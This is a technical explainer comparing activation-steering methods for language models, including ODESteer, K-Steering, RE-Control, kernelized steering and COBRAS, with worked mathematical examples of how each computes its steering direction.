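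The original goal of LiSeCo was to minimize the total size of the pushes over all layers. That problem has no simple solution, because each push changes the activations in later layers in complicated ways, so LiSeCo solves the problem separately at each layer. It guarantees that the probe's score ends up in the allowed range. The LiSeCo paper acknowledges that extending the guarantee to the text would take much stronger assumptions.

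Adjusting the strength can't correct a wrong direction. In the example with bell curves of different widths, an activation at 5 is about twice as common among negatives as among positives, and it has to move left. A linear probe fitted to those classes scores it higher than an activation at 2, the center of the positive class, so the rule would push it right or leave it alone. Braun's data also suggest that adjusting the strength for each activation has limited benefit. Relative to their average, the lengths of the pair differences varied about as much in the easy datasets as in the hard ones, so he attributes unreliable steering mainly to pair differences that point in different directions.

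### Rotating toward a fixed target

A constant gradient can also produce a varying direction if the measure of distance depends on the activation. If the length of a step v is √(v·Mv), the steepest direction for a gradient θ is M⁻¹θ, which varies with the activation if M does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats choosing a steering method as choosing a geometry in this sense. Ordinary linear steering assumes flat space, in which every region is equally valid, while manifold steering derives its geometry from naturally occurring activations.

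Several methods use a sphere instead, keeping the activation's length fixed and changing only its direction from the origin. One reason is that activations at a given layer have similar lengths. Dalili and colleagues found that the standard deviation of these lengths was only 2.5 to 7.3% of the mean in four models. *Angular Steering* (2025) adds that a common normalization step rescales activations to a fixed length, which emphasizes their direction over their magnitude.

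For an activation x of length one, moving along the sphere means removing the part of θ that would change the length:

θ − (θ·x)x

Let θ = (1, 0). At x = (−0.6, 0.8), the component of θ orthogonal to x points along (0.8, 0.6), and at x = (−0.6, −0.8) it points along (0.8, −0.6). These directions are 74 degrees apart, although both lead toward θ along the unit circle.

In a real model the variation may be much smaller. If the cosine between the activation and θ has magnitude 0.1, removing the component of θ along the activation turns the direction by less than 6 degrees. The local direction changes substantially only for activations that point mostly toward or away from the target.

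Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, combine a linear probe with this kind of movement. They use the probe's boundary as a mirror through the origin. Ideally each activation would have its own mirror, but storing them all would take too much memory, so they train one per layer. The method leaves an activation alone if the probe classifies it as positive. Otherwise, it computes the activation's mirror image,

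a′ = a − 2(θ·a/|θ|²)θ

and a small network predicts an angle between 0 and 180 degrees from the activation. The method then rotates the activation by that angle in the plane that contains both a and a′. Since a and a′ differ only by a multiple of θ, this plane also contains θ. The network learns from pairs, with the angle between a negative activation and its positive partner as the correct answer.

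The predicted angle seems to matter more than the mirror. In Llama 2 7B Chat, removing the angle prediction lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct answer from 51.8% to 30.1%, close to the unsteered model's 29.6%. This is probably because reflection barely changes activations near the mirror. Reflecting an activation 3 degrees from the mirror turns it by only 6 degrees, while the network can predict a much larger rotation.

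*Spherical Steering* (2026) uses the unit-length mean difference as its target instead of a probe's weights, and rotates activations toward it along the shortest path on the sphere. A gate sets the strength by comparing how closely the activation aligns with the target and with the opposite direction. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), which tests the method, an activation is rotated only if this comparison sufficiently favours the opposite direction.

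Dalili and colleagues turn the same comparison into a smooth strength factor,

s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κc))

where c is the cosine between the activation and the target, and κ sets how sharply the strength changes. With κ = 5, the factor is 0.88 at a cosine of −0.2 and 0.12 at 0.2.

Rotating an activation toward a fixed target direction is closely related to adding that direction with a variable strength. For example, rotating (−0.6, 0.8) by 37 degrees toward (1, 0) gives (0, 1), and so does adding (0.6, 0) and rescaling the result to length one. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that if the strength of addition varies so that every token ends up with the same alignment to the target, restoring each activation's original length gives the same result as spherical steering.

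On a sphere, the local direction depends on the activation, but only through the activation's position relative to one fixed vector. It does not reflect where positive activations are common in other parts of the space. If a behaviour takes two forms whose activations point in opposite directions from the origin, rotating toward the first form moves activations away from the second, even those that started close to the second.

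## How does steering by a nonlinear classifier's gradient work?

ODESteer, a method by Zhao and colleagues, fits logistic regression to nonlinear features of the activation instead of the raw activation. This keeps the log-density-ratio reading and lets the steering direction vary with the activation. Other methods follow the gradient of a neural network trained to recognise several styles of text or to predict a reward.

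### ODESteer's score

ODESteer first divides each activation by its length, u = a/|a|, to make the fit more stable. It then computes a vector φ(u) of 8,000 features, each a random mixture of products of pairs of coordinates, and fits logistic regression to these features. With the usual correction for class sizes, the estimated log-density ratio is

h(a) = w·φ(u) + b + log(N−/N+)

where w has one weight per feature. All of this happens once per behaviour, before the model writes any text.

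The mixtures save space. A full degree-2 polynomial has a constant, a term for every coordinate and a term for every product of two coordinates. A Llama 3.1 8B activation has 4,096 coordinates, which gives about 8.4 million terms, far too many to handle comfortably with some 2,400 training activations from TruthfulQA. Zhao and colleagues compress the terms with polynomial count sketch, a technique from Pham and Pagh (2013).

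### How count sketch works

A count sketch shortens a long vector by assigning each coordinate a random bucket and a random sign, then adding up the signed entries in each bucket. The buckets and signs stay the same for every vector. Coordinates that share a bucket introduce errors, but the random signs make these errors cancel on average, so the expected dot product of two sketches equals the dot product of the original vectors.

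The method sketches products of coordinates by making two short sketches with independent buckets and signs. If coordinate i is in bucket p of the first sketch and coordinate j is in bucket q of the second, their product goes into bucket p + q, wrapping around after the last bucket, and its sign is the product of the two signs. A fast Fourier transform computes all the bucket totals directly from the two sketches, without listing the millions of products.

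Take the vector (3, 2) and four buckets numbered 0 to 3. Suppose the first sketch puts the first coordinate in bucket 0 with a plus sign and the second in bucket 1 with a minus sign, which gives (3, −2, 0, 0). The second sketch puts them in buckets 2 and 1, both with a plus sign, which gives (0, 2, 3, 0). The squares of the coordinates, 9 and 4, both go into bucket 2, the 4 with a minus sign. The cross products, 6 and −6, go into buckets 1 and 3. The result is (0, 6, 5, −6).

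Bucket 2 now contains the difference between the two squares. A classifier using these features can't give weight to one square without giving the opposite weight to the other. ODESteer has the same limitation on a much larger scale, since each of its 8,000 buckets adds up about 2,100 products.

To include the constant and the single coordinates, the method multiplies u by √0.1 and appends a 1 before sketching. With these settings, the features of two activations x and y have a dot product of approximately

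K(x, y) = (0.1 x·y + 1)²

This is a polynomial kernel, a measure of how similar two vectors are. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for all datasets and models.

### The link to two Gaussians

Without the scaling and the sketch, a degree-2 score would have the form

h(a) = ½ a·Aa + β·a + c

with a symmetric matrix A, a vector β and a constant c. The log-density ratio of two Gaussians with different covariances has exactly this form, because its gradient is the affine function derived earlier, Aa + β. A degree-2 classifier can therefore represent the case in which a linear probe fails because the covariances differ. It doesn't require the classes to be Gaussian either. It requires only that the positive density equal the negative one times the exponential of a quadratic.

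The sketch restricts A and β, because 8,000 weights can't set 8.4 million coefficients independently. Unit scaling discards the activation's length. In the one-number example where positives follow N(0, 1) and negatives N(0, 9), scaling turns every number into 1 or −1, and the difference between the classes disappears. Dalili and colleagues found that lengths at a given layer of a real model vary little, so the loss matters less there. But the score then estimates the ratio only for the activation's direction from the origin, without anything its length might add. Scaling Gaussian activations also makes their log ratio only approximately quadratic.

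Scaling affects the gradient too. If f(u) is the score as a function of the scaled activation, the chain rule gives

∇h(a) = (∇f(u) − (u·∇f(u)) u) / |a|

As in rotation on a sphere, differentiating through the scaling removes the part of ∇f that points along the activation. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether they do this or use ∇f directly. For an activation a = (3, 4) and ∇f = (1, 0), differentiating through the scaling gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from ∇f. The difference is small if ∇f is nearly perpendicular to the activation.

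### How much the direction can vary

A nonlinear score does not guarantee a direction that varies much. Scikit-learn, the library Zhao and colleagues used, applies a ridge penalty to logistic regression by default. With such a penalty, the fitted weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' features,

w = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(uᵢ)

where αᵢ is positive for positive examples and negative for negative ones. Apart from sketching error, the gradient of the score with respect to u is then

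∇f(u) = 0.2 Σᵢ αᵢ (1 + 0.1 uᵢ·u) uᵢ

The direction is a sum that moves the activation toward positive examples and away from negative ones. The activation being steered affects this direction only through the factor in brackets, which always lies between 0.9 and 1.1 because all the vectors have length one.

Suppose we have one positive example, (1, 0), and one negative example, (0, 1), with equal and opposite weights. The gradient points along (1.1, −1) at the positive example and along (1, −1.1) at the negative one. The two examples are 90 degrees apart, but their steering directions differ by only about 5 degrees. If the 0.1 in the kernel were 1, the steering directions would differ by 37 degrees.

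The variation can be larger when the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If the weighted sum of the training examples is zero, the small differences between the factors determine the whole direction. Zhao and colleagues don't report how far their direction turns between activations or along a path. Computing the cosines between the gradients at many activations would be an easy way to measure this, and would show how adaptive the method is in practice.

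### Ten small steps

To steer an activation, ODESteer computes the gradient and scales it to length one:

v(a) = ∇h(a) / |∇h(a)|, where ∇h(a) = J(a)ᵀw

J(a) is the matrix of derivatives of the 8,000 features with respect to the numbers in the activation. The method then takes ten steps, recomputing the direction before each one:

a_{k+1} = a_k + (T/10)·v(a_k)

Each of the ten steps has length T/10, so the whole path has length T. If the path bends, the activation ends up less than T from where it started.

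Zhao and colleagues describe steering as solving an ordinary differential equation, da/dt = v(a), where v(a) is the velocity of an activation at point a and t is how much steering it has received. Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for this, moves the activation in a straight line for a short interval, then recomputes the velocity. Ordinary activation addition is Euler's method with a single interval of length T.

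The earlier example with two numbers, whose gradient is (2, −0.75a₂), shows what smaller steps can achieve. Its log-density ratio is

h(a) = 2a₁ − 0.375a₂² − 1.31

An activation at (0, 2) has h = −2.8. One step of length 5 along the gradient there leads to (4, −1), where h is 6.3. This step moves the second coordinate past its best value, 0. Ten steps of length 0.5, with the gradient recomputed at each step, end at about (4.6, 0.3), where h is 7.9. A step of length 5 in the linear probe's fixed direction, (1, 0), leads to (5, 2), where h is 7.2. So a single long step along the local gradient can do worse than a fixed direction, even when the gradient is exact.

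Ten Euler steps seem to have been accurate enough in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Switching to the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the direction at four points per step, raised their combined score for truthful and informative answers by at most 0.6 percentage points in three models. ODESteer reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 7 to 9%.

### Does the barrier function give a guarantee?

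Zhao and colleagues call h a barrier function, a term from control theory. Engineers use barrier functions to keep a machine within safe limits, for example to keep a car on the road. The function is zero or positive in the desired region and negative outside it. A region is forward invariant if a system that enters it never leaves.

For their guarantee, Zhao and colleagues first state that if h always increases along the path, the activation eventually enters the region where h ≥ 0 and stays there. They then show that ODESteer meets this condition almost everywhere, because moving along the unit gradient raises h at the rate |∇h|, which is positive unless the gradient is zero.

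The second part is correct for exact solutions of the equation, but the first is not. Suppose the activation is a single number and h(a) = −e^(−a). The slope is positive everywhere, so v is always 1. If the activation starts at 0, then h = −e^(−t) at time t, which rises from −1 to −0.37 at t = 1 and −0.007 at t = 5 but never reaches zero.

In that example, h is negative everywhere, so there is no desired region to enter. But the claim can also fail when the region exists. In two dimensions, take

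h(x, y) = e^(−x)·(y⁴ − 2y² − 1)

The gradient of h is never zero, and h is positive wherever |y| exceeds about 1.55. But steering moves any activation that starts with |y| below 1 toward y = 0 and ever larger x. Along this path, h rises toward zero but stays negative, so the activation never enters the desired region, however strong the steering.

Zhao and colleagues say that they use a simplified form of the theorem. The definition in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) contains a further requirement on the rate of change, which has to satisfy

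dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

for some function α that increases with h and is zero at h = 0. With α(h) = h, for example, h has to rise at a rate of at least 1 when it is −1. This rules out a function such as −1 − e^(−t), which increases forever but stays below −1. It doesn't rule out −e^(−t), whose rate of increase is exactly −h. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) accordingly states the result as forward invariance and asymptotic stability of a non-empty set. Asymptotic stability means that nearby trajectories approach the set, which is weaker than entering it.

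The ten steps in ODESteer can also violate the condition that h always increases. If the gradient passes through the unit scaling, h depends only on the activation's direction, so it has a highest point on the sphere, where the gradient is zero. Because every step has the same length, an activation near such a point jumps back and forth across it instead of settling. In the one-number example with h(a) = log 3 − 4a²/9, a step of 0.5 moves an activation from 0.2 to −0.3, which lowers h.

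Zhao and colleagues plotted h along the paths of 100 negative activations from TruthfulQA and found that it consistently increased. This is evidence that the steps are small enough, but it doesn't show that h measures truthfulness, because following any function's gradient should raise that function. One can check whether an activation has reached the desired region by computing h after the last step.

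Invariance is also limited to the steering of one activation, because the variable t describes that steering and not the passage from one token to the next. After the model produces a token, it computes a new activation, which may again have a negative h.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply barrier functions across tokens instead. They train a neural network b(a) to be nonnegative for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. If the network classifies the current activation as unsafe, they treat the change since the previous token, s = aₜ − aₜ₋₁, as a velocity and replace it with the closest velocity s′ that satisfies

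∇b(aₜ)·s′ + αb(aₜ) ≥ 0

Here α is a positive constant that sets the strength of the correction. With a single constraint, the correction is a multiple of ∇b(aₜ), so its direction varies with the activation, and it is only as large as the condition requires. The method includes the rate term that ODESteer omits, but it relies on a local approximation of how activations change.

The network's training loss falls to zero once every safe training activation has a nonnegative score and every unsafe one has a score below a chosen margin, so the score isn't an estimated log-density ratio. Many functions with different gradients meet that condition. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if the learned function captures the intended safety property.

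The same condition applies to ODESteer. A positive h means that, under the fitted classifier, the activation is more typical of positive examples than of negative ones. If benign and toxic comments in the training data differ in subject, steering may raise h partly by changing the subject. Steering may also move the activation to a region with few examples of either class, where the estimated ratio is unreliable.

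### K-Steering

ODESteer uses two classes. K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, is designed to steer toward several attributes at once, such as an empathetic and concise tone, and away from others. It extends work by Kirch and colleagues (2024), who used the gradients of nonlinear two-class probes to jailbreak models.

K-Steering trains one neural network on activations from the last token of each text. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and K outputs, one for each attribute. A softmax converts these outputs, called logits, into probabilities. Oozeer and colleagues built one dataset with six conversational tones and another with ten debating styles.

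Their first algorithm defines a loss from the logits:

L(a) = −(mean logit of the wanted attributes) + (mean logit of the unwanted ones)

It then moves the activation down the gradient of this loss, one or more times:

a_{k+1} = a_k − αγᵏ ∇L(a_k)

The constant α sets the size of the first step, and γ makes later steps smaller. Unlike ODESteer, the method doesn't scale the gradient to length one, so a steeper slope gives a longer step.

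The log-density-ratio reading carries over when there are both wanted and unwanted attributes. For an ideal classifier with logits zᵢ and zⱼ for attributes i and j,

zᵢ − zⱼ = log pᵢ(a) − log pⱼ(a) + log(Nᵢ/Nⱼ)

where pᵢ is the density of activations with attribute i and Nᵢ is the number of examples. Moving toward i and away from j therefore follows the gradient of the log-density ratio between them. With several attributes on each side, the loss compares the averages of their log densities.

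A single logit has no such meaning. Adding the same function of the activation to all K logits changes their gradients but leaves every probability unchanged, so training can't determine that function. If K-Steering is given only attributes to steer toward, and none to avoid, part of its direction may come from this arbitrary function. Oozeer and colleagues' main experiments are of this kind, with one, two or three target attributes. Using the log-probability instead of the logit would remove the ambiguity, because it compares the attribute with the whole pool of training data.

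The algorithm steers every token in the sequence and averages the loss over all of them. The network scores each activation separately, so the gradient at one token doesn't depend on the activations at the others, although Oozeer and colleagues write that this approach takes the context of the whole sequence into account. Averaging only divides each token's gradient by the number of tokens. With the same α, each activation in a 100-token sequence would move one tenth as far as in a 10-token sequence.

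The network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so it is linear within each region of activation space where the same units are active. Its gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the edges, so steps within one region all go in the same direction. When Oozeer and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B toward one debating style and away from another, steering with small values of α kept improving over ten steps. Values near 3 worked best with two steps, and larger values quickly made the text incoherent.

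The second algorithm removes unwanted attributes in a single step. It computes the gradient g of their mean logit at the activation a, then reflects a as Householder pseudo-rotation does, but with g in place of the probe's weights, so the plane of reflection depends on the activation. The reflection lowers the logit only if a·g is positive, although Oozeer and colleagues describe it as pushing the activation away from the unwanted attribute. Near a, the logit is approximately a·g plus a constant, so the reflection changes it by about −2a·g. If a·g is −1 and the constant is 5, the logit rises from about 4 to about 6. This can happen because the plane of reflection passes through the origin, which needn't lie on the classifier's boundary. Checking the sign of a·g before each reflection would avoid this problem.

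### RE-Control and predicted reward

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024), Kong, Wang and colleagues presented an earlier method, RE-Control, which follows the gradient of a learned function that predicts how good the finished response will be. They call this function a value function, a term from reinforcement learning for the total reward expected from a given state.

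The value function V is trained on responses written by the model, several for each prompt. A reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences, scores each finished response, and V learns to predict that score from the activation at each token. At the last token, V's target is the score itself. At every earlier token, the target is V's own prediction at the next token, so information about the score gradually spreads backward through the response.

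Training the value function takes a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) notes that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts from one dataset. The value function is small compared with a language model. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which adds losses based on preferred and rejected responses, uses the same three-layer architecture as RE-Control, with about 34 million weights.

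While the model writes, RE-Control starts with a push u of zero and repeats the update

u ← u + α∇V(a + u)

a fixed number of times before each new token. It adds the push at the last layer, just before the model computes the probabilities of the next token. A small step size and a limited number of updates keep the activation close to its original position.

Zhao and colleagues include this method in their account by setting h(a) = V(a) − ε, where ε is a threshold for acceptable reward and doesn't affect the gradient. But V(a) estimates an average reward, so it isn't a density ratio, which compares how common an activation is in each of two classes. An activation that leads to a reward of 10 one time in ten, and otherwise to 0, has the same value as one that always leads to a reward of 1. If a response counts as positive when its reward is above 5, only the first activation can lead to a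 positive response.

The two approaches coincide in the special case where the reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The expected reward is then the probability of a good response, and its log-odds equal the log-density ratio between activations from good and bad responses, plus a constant. The gradients of V and h therefore point in the same direction. Kong and colleagues used continuous rewards, which averaged about 5.9 on one dataset and −5.7 on another for the same unsteered model, so their scores can't be probabilities.

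The RE-Control tests also show that a high score doesn't guarantee good text. As the number of updates increased, the average reward rose, fell and then rose again, while measures of coherence and diversity dropped to nearly zero. These rewards came from the reward model, whose scores could not be trusted on text that far from normal. RE-Control therefore uses the settings with the highest sum of reward, coherence and diversity on separate prompts.

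### Recursive feature machines

A method can fit a nonlinear classifier and still steer in a fixed direction. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a recursive feature machine at each layer to predict whether a prompt contains a concept, using as few as 64 labelled prompts. xRFM belongs to the same family of models.

The predictor f compares a new activation with the training activations through the kernel

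K_M(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)·M(x − z)) / L)

Here L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts toward distance. At first M is the identity, so all directions count equally. After fitting f, the algorithm computes its gradient at each of the n training activations and replaces M with the average outer product of these gradients:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

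The new M gives more weight to directions along which the prediction changes quickly. The algorithm then refits f with this M and repeats the two steps several times.

For steering, Beaglehole and colleagues take the top eigenvector of M, the single direction that accounts for most of the squared gradient. They call it c and add the same multiple of it to the activation of every token at that layer:

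ã = a + εc

Recursive feature machines use nonlinear gradients to find a fixed direction for each layer. This direction is the same for every activation in that layer.

This method can find a direction where a linear probe finds none. In the example with two kinds of refusal on opposite sides of the negative activations, the gradients are about 3 on one side and −3 on the other, so they average to zero. Their squares average to 9, so M still identifies the axis that separates refusals from other responses. But squaring removes the sign, so M doesn't determine which way the eigenvector c points along that axis. Either way, adding c moves some activations toward the nearer group of refusals and others away from it. The gradient of f at each activation would distinguish the two cases, but Beaglehole and colleagues use those gradients only to compute M.

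## How do kernel methods compute a direction from stored examples?

Kernel methods store the training activations and compare each new activation with them directly, whereas ODESteer and K-Steering train a classifier on them and steer using only its weights. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) derives a steering direction from comparisons with the stored activations, without training anything.

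### Pulls and pushes

The most common kernel, or measure of similarity, is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, x) = exp(−|a − x|² / (2σ²))

The kernel is 1 when the two activations coincide, 0.61 when they are a distance σ apart, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The constant σ, called the bandwidth, sets how far a stored example's influence reaches.

Kernelized Activation Steering scores an activation by its average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones:

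S(a) = (1/N+) Σᵢ k(a, xᵢ⁺) − (1/N−) Σⱼ k(a, xⱼ⁻)

The gradient of k(a, x) with respect to a is k(a, x)·(x − a)/σ², so the gradient of the score is

∇S(a) = (1/σ²) [ (1/N+) Σᵢ k(a, xᵢ⁺)(xᵢ⁺ − a) − (1/N−) Σⱼ k(a, xⱼ⁻)(xⱼ⁻ − a) ]

The vector xᵢ⁺ − a points from the activation to a positive example, so each positive example pulls the activation toward itself. The terms for negative examples have a minus sign, so each negative example pushes the activation away. The strength of each pull or push is the example's distance from the activation multiplied by its similarity to it. This product is greatest at a distance of σ, and examples much nearer or farther have little effect.

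The method then takes a step of length η along the gradient:

ã = a + η·∇S(a)/|∇S(a)|

One step is the default. Abdullaev and colleagues also allow a penalty for moving far from the original activation, but the penalty's gradient is zero at the starting point, so it doesn't affect a single step.

They prove that a short enough step always raises the score. They consider their bound on the step length conservative and tune η instead, so a step can overshoot. With one positive example at 2, one negative example at 0 and σ = 1, a step from 2 to 4 lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.14.

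### The mean difference as a special case

Any kernel of this kind is a dot product between two lists of features, k(a, x) = φ(a)·φ(x). The score is therefore the dot product of φ(a) with the mean features of the positive examples minus the mean features of the negative ones, which is the mean difference computed from features instead of raw activations. For the Gaussian kernel the list of features is infinitely long, but we can compute the score from the kernel values without writing the list out.

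With the linear kernel k(a, x) = a·x, the features are the activation itself. The gradient of a·x is x, so

∇S(a) = μ+ − μ− = Δμ

and the method reduces to ordinary steering with the mean difference. A Gaussian kernel with a very large bandwidth has almost the same effect. All similarities are then close to 1, the terms in a cancel, and the gradient approaches Δμ/σ².

A quadratic kernel, (a·x + c)², gives the gradient

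∇S(a) = 2(M+ − M−)a + 2cΔμ

where M+ and M− are the average outer products of the positive and negative activations with themselves. Like ODESteer's score, this one is quadratic in the activation. The difference is in the weights: Kernelized Activation Steering gives every positive example the weight 1/N+ and every negative one −1/N−, whereas ODESteer fits the weights by logistic regression.

With a linear kernel, equal weights give Δμ and fitted weights give the probe's θ, so the two nonlinear methods extend the two fixed directions compared earlier. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best function for telling two distributions apart uses a mean in feature space weighted by precision, the inverse of covariance, which is the counterpart of Σ⁻¹Δμ. Since Δμ has mostly steered better than Σ⁻¹Δμ, equal weights are a sensible default for steering,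 but Abdullaev and colleagues don't compare them with the precision-weighted version.

### The witness function

Statisticians already used the score S to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) look for a smooth function whose average is as high as possible on one sample and as low as possible on the other. The kernel limits how large and how rough the function may be. The largest possible gap between the two averages is the maximum mean discrepancy, and the function that achieves it is the witness function. Abdullaev and colleagues prove that S is the witness function multiplied by a constant, so their method moves each activation in a direction that increases the witness function.

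In one example, Gretton and colleagues compare a Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The witness function, computed from 20,000 samples with σ = 0.5, is negative at the center and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. If the Gaussian were the positive class, steering toward it would have to move an activation at the center outward and one in the tails inward.

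The mean difference is zero here, and a quadratic kernel fails too, because it can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. With a Gaussian kernel, the witness function is zero everywhere only if the two distributions are identical. Abdullaev and colleagues use this property to argue for nonlinear kernels. The property guarantees that enough data will reveal any difference between the classes, but the model's later layers may not respond to that difference.

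### A difference of densities instead of a ratio

With unlimited examples, the score is proportional to

P+(a) − P−(a)

where P+ and P− are the class densities after smoothing by the kernel. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) cautions that the witness function is not an estimate of p+ − p− itself, although it does measure where the two densities differ. More data doesn't remove the smoothing as long as the bandwidth stays the same.

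A logistic probe and ODESteer estimate a log-density ratio instead. For the smoothed densities, the two gradients are

∇(P+ − P−) = P+·∇log P+ − P−·∇log P−

∇log(P+/P−) = ∇log P+ − ∇log P−

The gradient of the density difference weights each class by its smoothed density at the activation. Where the two densities are equal, this gradient points the same way as the gradient of the log density ratio. But at most activations that need steering, negative activations are much more common nearby, so the negative class dominates the gradient of the difference and the location of the positives hardly affects it.

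In the example with one positive activation at 2 and one negative at 0, if σ = 1, the two kernels have the same shape as the bell curves in the first example of a log-density ratio, so the log of their ratio is again 2a − 2.

| Activation | Pull of the positive example | Push of the negative example | Slope of the difference | Slope of the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.03 | −0.61 | −0.57 | 2 |
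| 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.61 | 0.03 | −0.57 | 2 |

At −1, the positive example is three bandwidths away and has almost no effect on the gradient, so the negative example pushes the activation left, away from the positive one. Because the method scales the gradient to length one, the activation moves a full step in the wrong direction. The same happens everywhere to the left of about −0.2. To the right of about 2.2, the gradient of the score points back toward the positive example, while the gradient of the log ratio still points right.

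The same problem occurs with many stored examples. If the stored activations follow two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and σ is still 1, the direction reverses at −0.55, and 29% of negative activations lie to the left of that point. With σ = 3, it reverses at −2.2, which affects only about 1% of them. So a narrow kernel does worse in the simplest case, where the mean difference moves every activation the right way.

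The kernel score does better when a behaviour takes two forms. In the example with refusals centered at 3 and −3 and negative activations at 0, it moves an activation at 0.5 to the right and one at −0.5 to the left. In each case, the nearer refusals pull the activation in that direction and the negatives push it the same way.

### COBRAS and the Schrödinger bridge

COBRAS, Dalili and colleagues' method, also stores both sets of examples, but its objective is a ratio. It scales every activation to length one, placing it on a sphere, and measures the distance between two activations by the angle θ between them. After steering, it restores the activation's original length.

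It starts from a problem about randomly moving particles that Erwin Schrödinger posed in the 1930s. Here, the particles are first distributed over the sphere like the negative activations. Each moves at random with no preferred direction, yet some time later they are distributed like the positive activations. Many collections of paths could connect the two distributions. The Schrödinger bridge is the one closest to undirected random motion, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

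Finding the bridge requires only the start and end points. Once each pair of endpoints has a probability, the best paths between them are simply those of the random motion. With stored examples, the unknown is therefore a table with one row per negative example, one column per positive example, and a probability in each cell. COBRAS begins with reference weights that favour nearby pairs,

Qⱼᵢ ∝ exp(−θⱼᵢ² / (2ε))

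where θⱼᵢ is the angle between negative example j and positive example i, and ε controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The exponent θⱼᵢ²/(2ε) is the transport cost of the pair. In the final table, each row has to sum to 1/N− and each column to 1/N+, so that every example counts equally.

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds this table by rescaling all the rows to the right sum, then all the columns, and repeating. For example, with two negative examples as rows and two positive examples as columns, the reference weights might be 0.8 and 0.2 in the first row and 0.4 and 0.4 in the second. Every row and column should sum to 0.5. Rescaling the rows gives (0.40, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.25), and rescaling the columns then gives (0.31, 0.14) and (0.19, 0.36). Further rounds converge to (1/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/3). The second negative example is equally close to both positives, but it is matched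 mainly with the second because the first negative example uses most of the first positive's total of 0.5.

The accumulated multiplier of each row or column is called a Schrödinger potential, written φⱼ for a negative example and ψᵢ for a positive one. Dalili and colleagues run five rounds and set ε to the square of the median distance from an example to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

### The steering field of COBRAS

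In the continuous version of the problem, a smooth flow carries the negative distribution to the positive one, and its velocity is proportional to the gradient of log(ψ/φ), where ψ and φ are the potentials. This motivates the field. At each moment, the density along the bridge is proportional to the product ψφ, so neither potential is the density of a class, and ψ/φ is not the density ratio p+/p−.

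The fitted potentials exist only at the stored examples. To get a direction at any other activation, COBRAS uses kernels K(a, x) = exp(−θ²/(2b)), with bandwidth b and θ the angle between a and x. If t(a, x) is the arrow at a that points along the shortest arc to x and has the length of that arc, the steering field is

v(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ⁺(a)·t(a, xᵢ⁺) − Σⱼ wⱼ⁻(a)·t(a, xⱼ⁻)

The first sum attracts the activation to the positive examples and the second repels it from the negative ones. The weight of a positive example is

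wᵢ⁺(a) ∝ K(a, xᵢ⁺) · Σⱼ φⱼ Qⱼᵢ K(a, xⱼ⁻)

A positive example therefore gets more weight if it is close to both the activation and the negative examples around that activation. The same rule applies to negative examples, with the classes swapped.

Within each class, the weights sum to one. This is the main difference from Kernelized Activation Steering, where a distant class loses influence. With one positive example at 2 and one negative example at 0 on a line, attraction minus repulsion is (2 − a) − (0 − a) = 2 for every activation a, so every activation moves in the positive direction.

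COBRAS takes ten steps, recomputing the field before each one. A step follows an arc of the sphere for a length of

(T/10)·s·g·θ₀

T sets the overall steering strength. The factor s, described earlier, weakens steering for activations already aligned with Δμ, and the gate g weakens it on unfamiliar prompts. The initial angle between the activation and Δμ is θ₀. With T = 0.65, the default κ = 20 and an open gate, an activation whose cosine with Δμ is −0.05 turns by about 5 degrees per step, or 53 degrees over the whole path.

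### What Proposition 1 proves

The link to the log-density ratio is Proposition 1 of Dalili and colleagues. They hold the stored examples and the bandwidth b fixed and let ε grow without limit. All the transport costs then shrink to zero, so the reference weights no longer favour any pair, and the field approaches

b·∇log( p̂+(a) / p̂−(a) )

where p̂+ and p̂− are kernel density estimates, the averages of K(a, x) over the positive and the negative examples, and the gradient is taken along the sphere.

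The proof compares the weights in the two fields. If c is the largest transport cost, every weight in COBRAS is within a factor of e^c of the corresponding weight in the limit. No arrow is longer than π, so the two fields differ by at most

2π(e^(π²/(2ε)) − 1)

which falls in proportion to 1/ε when ε is large. At ε = 1,000 this is 0.03. But each field is at most 2π long, so the bound is of little use until ε exceeds about 7. In practice ε is a squared distance between near neighbours. Unless those neighbours are more than 90 degrees apart, it is below 2.5, so the proposition says little about the field that COBRAS actually follows. The field also isn't the exact gradient of a ratio for finite ε, because Dalili and colleagues treat the inner sum in each weight as a constant when they differentiate.

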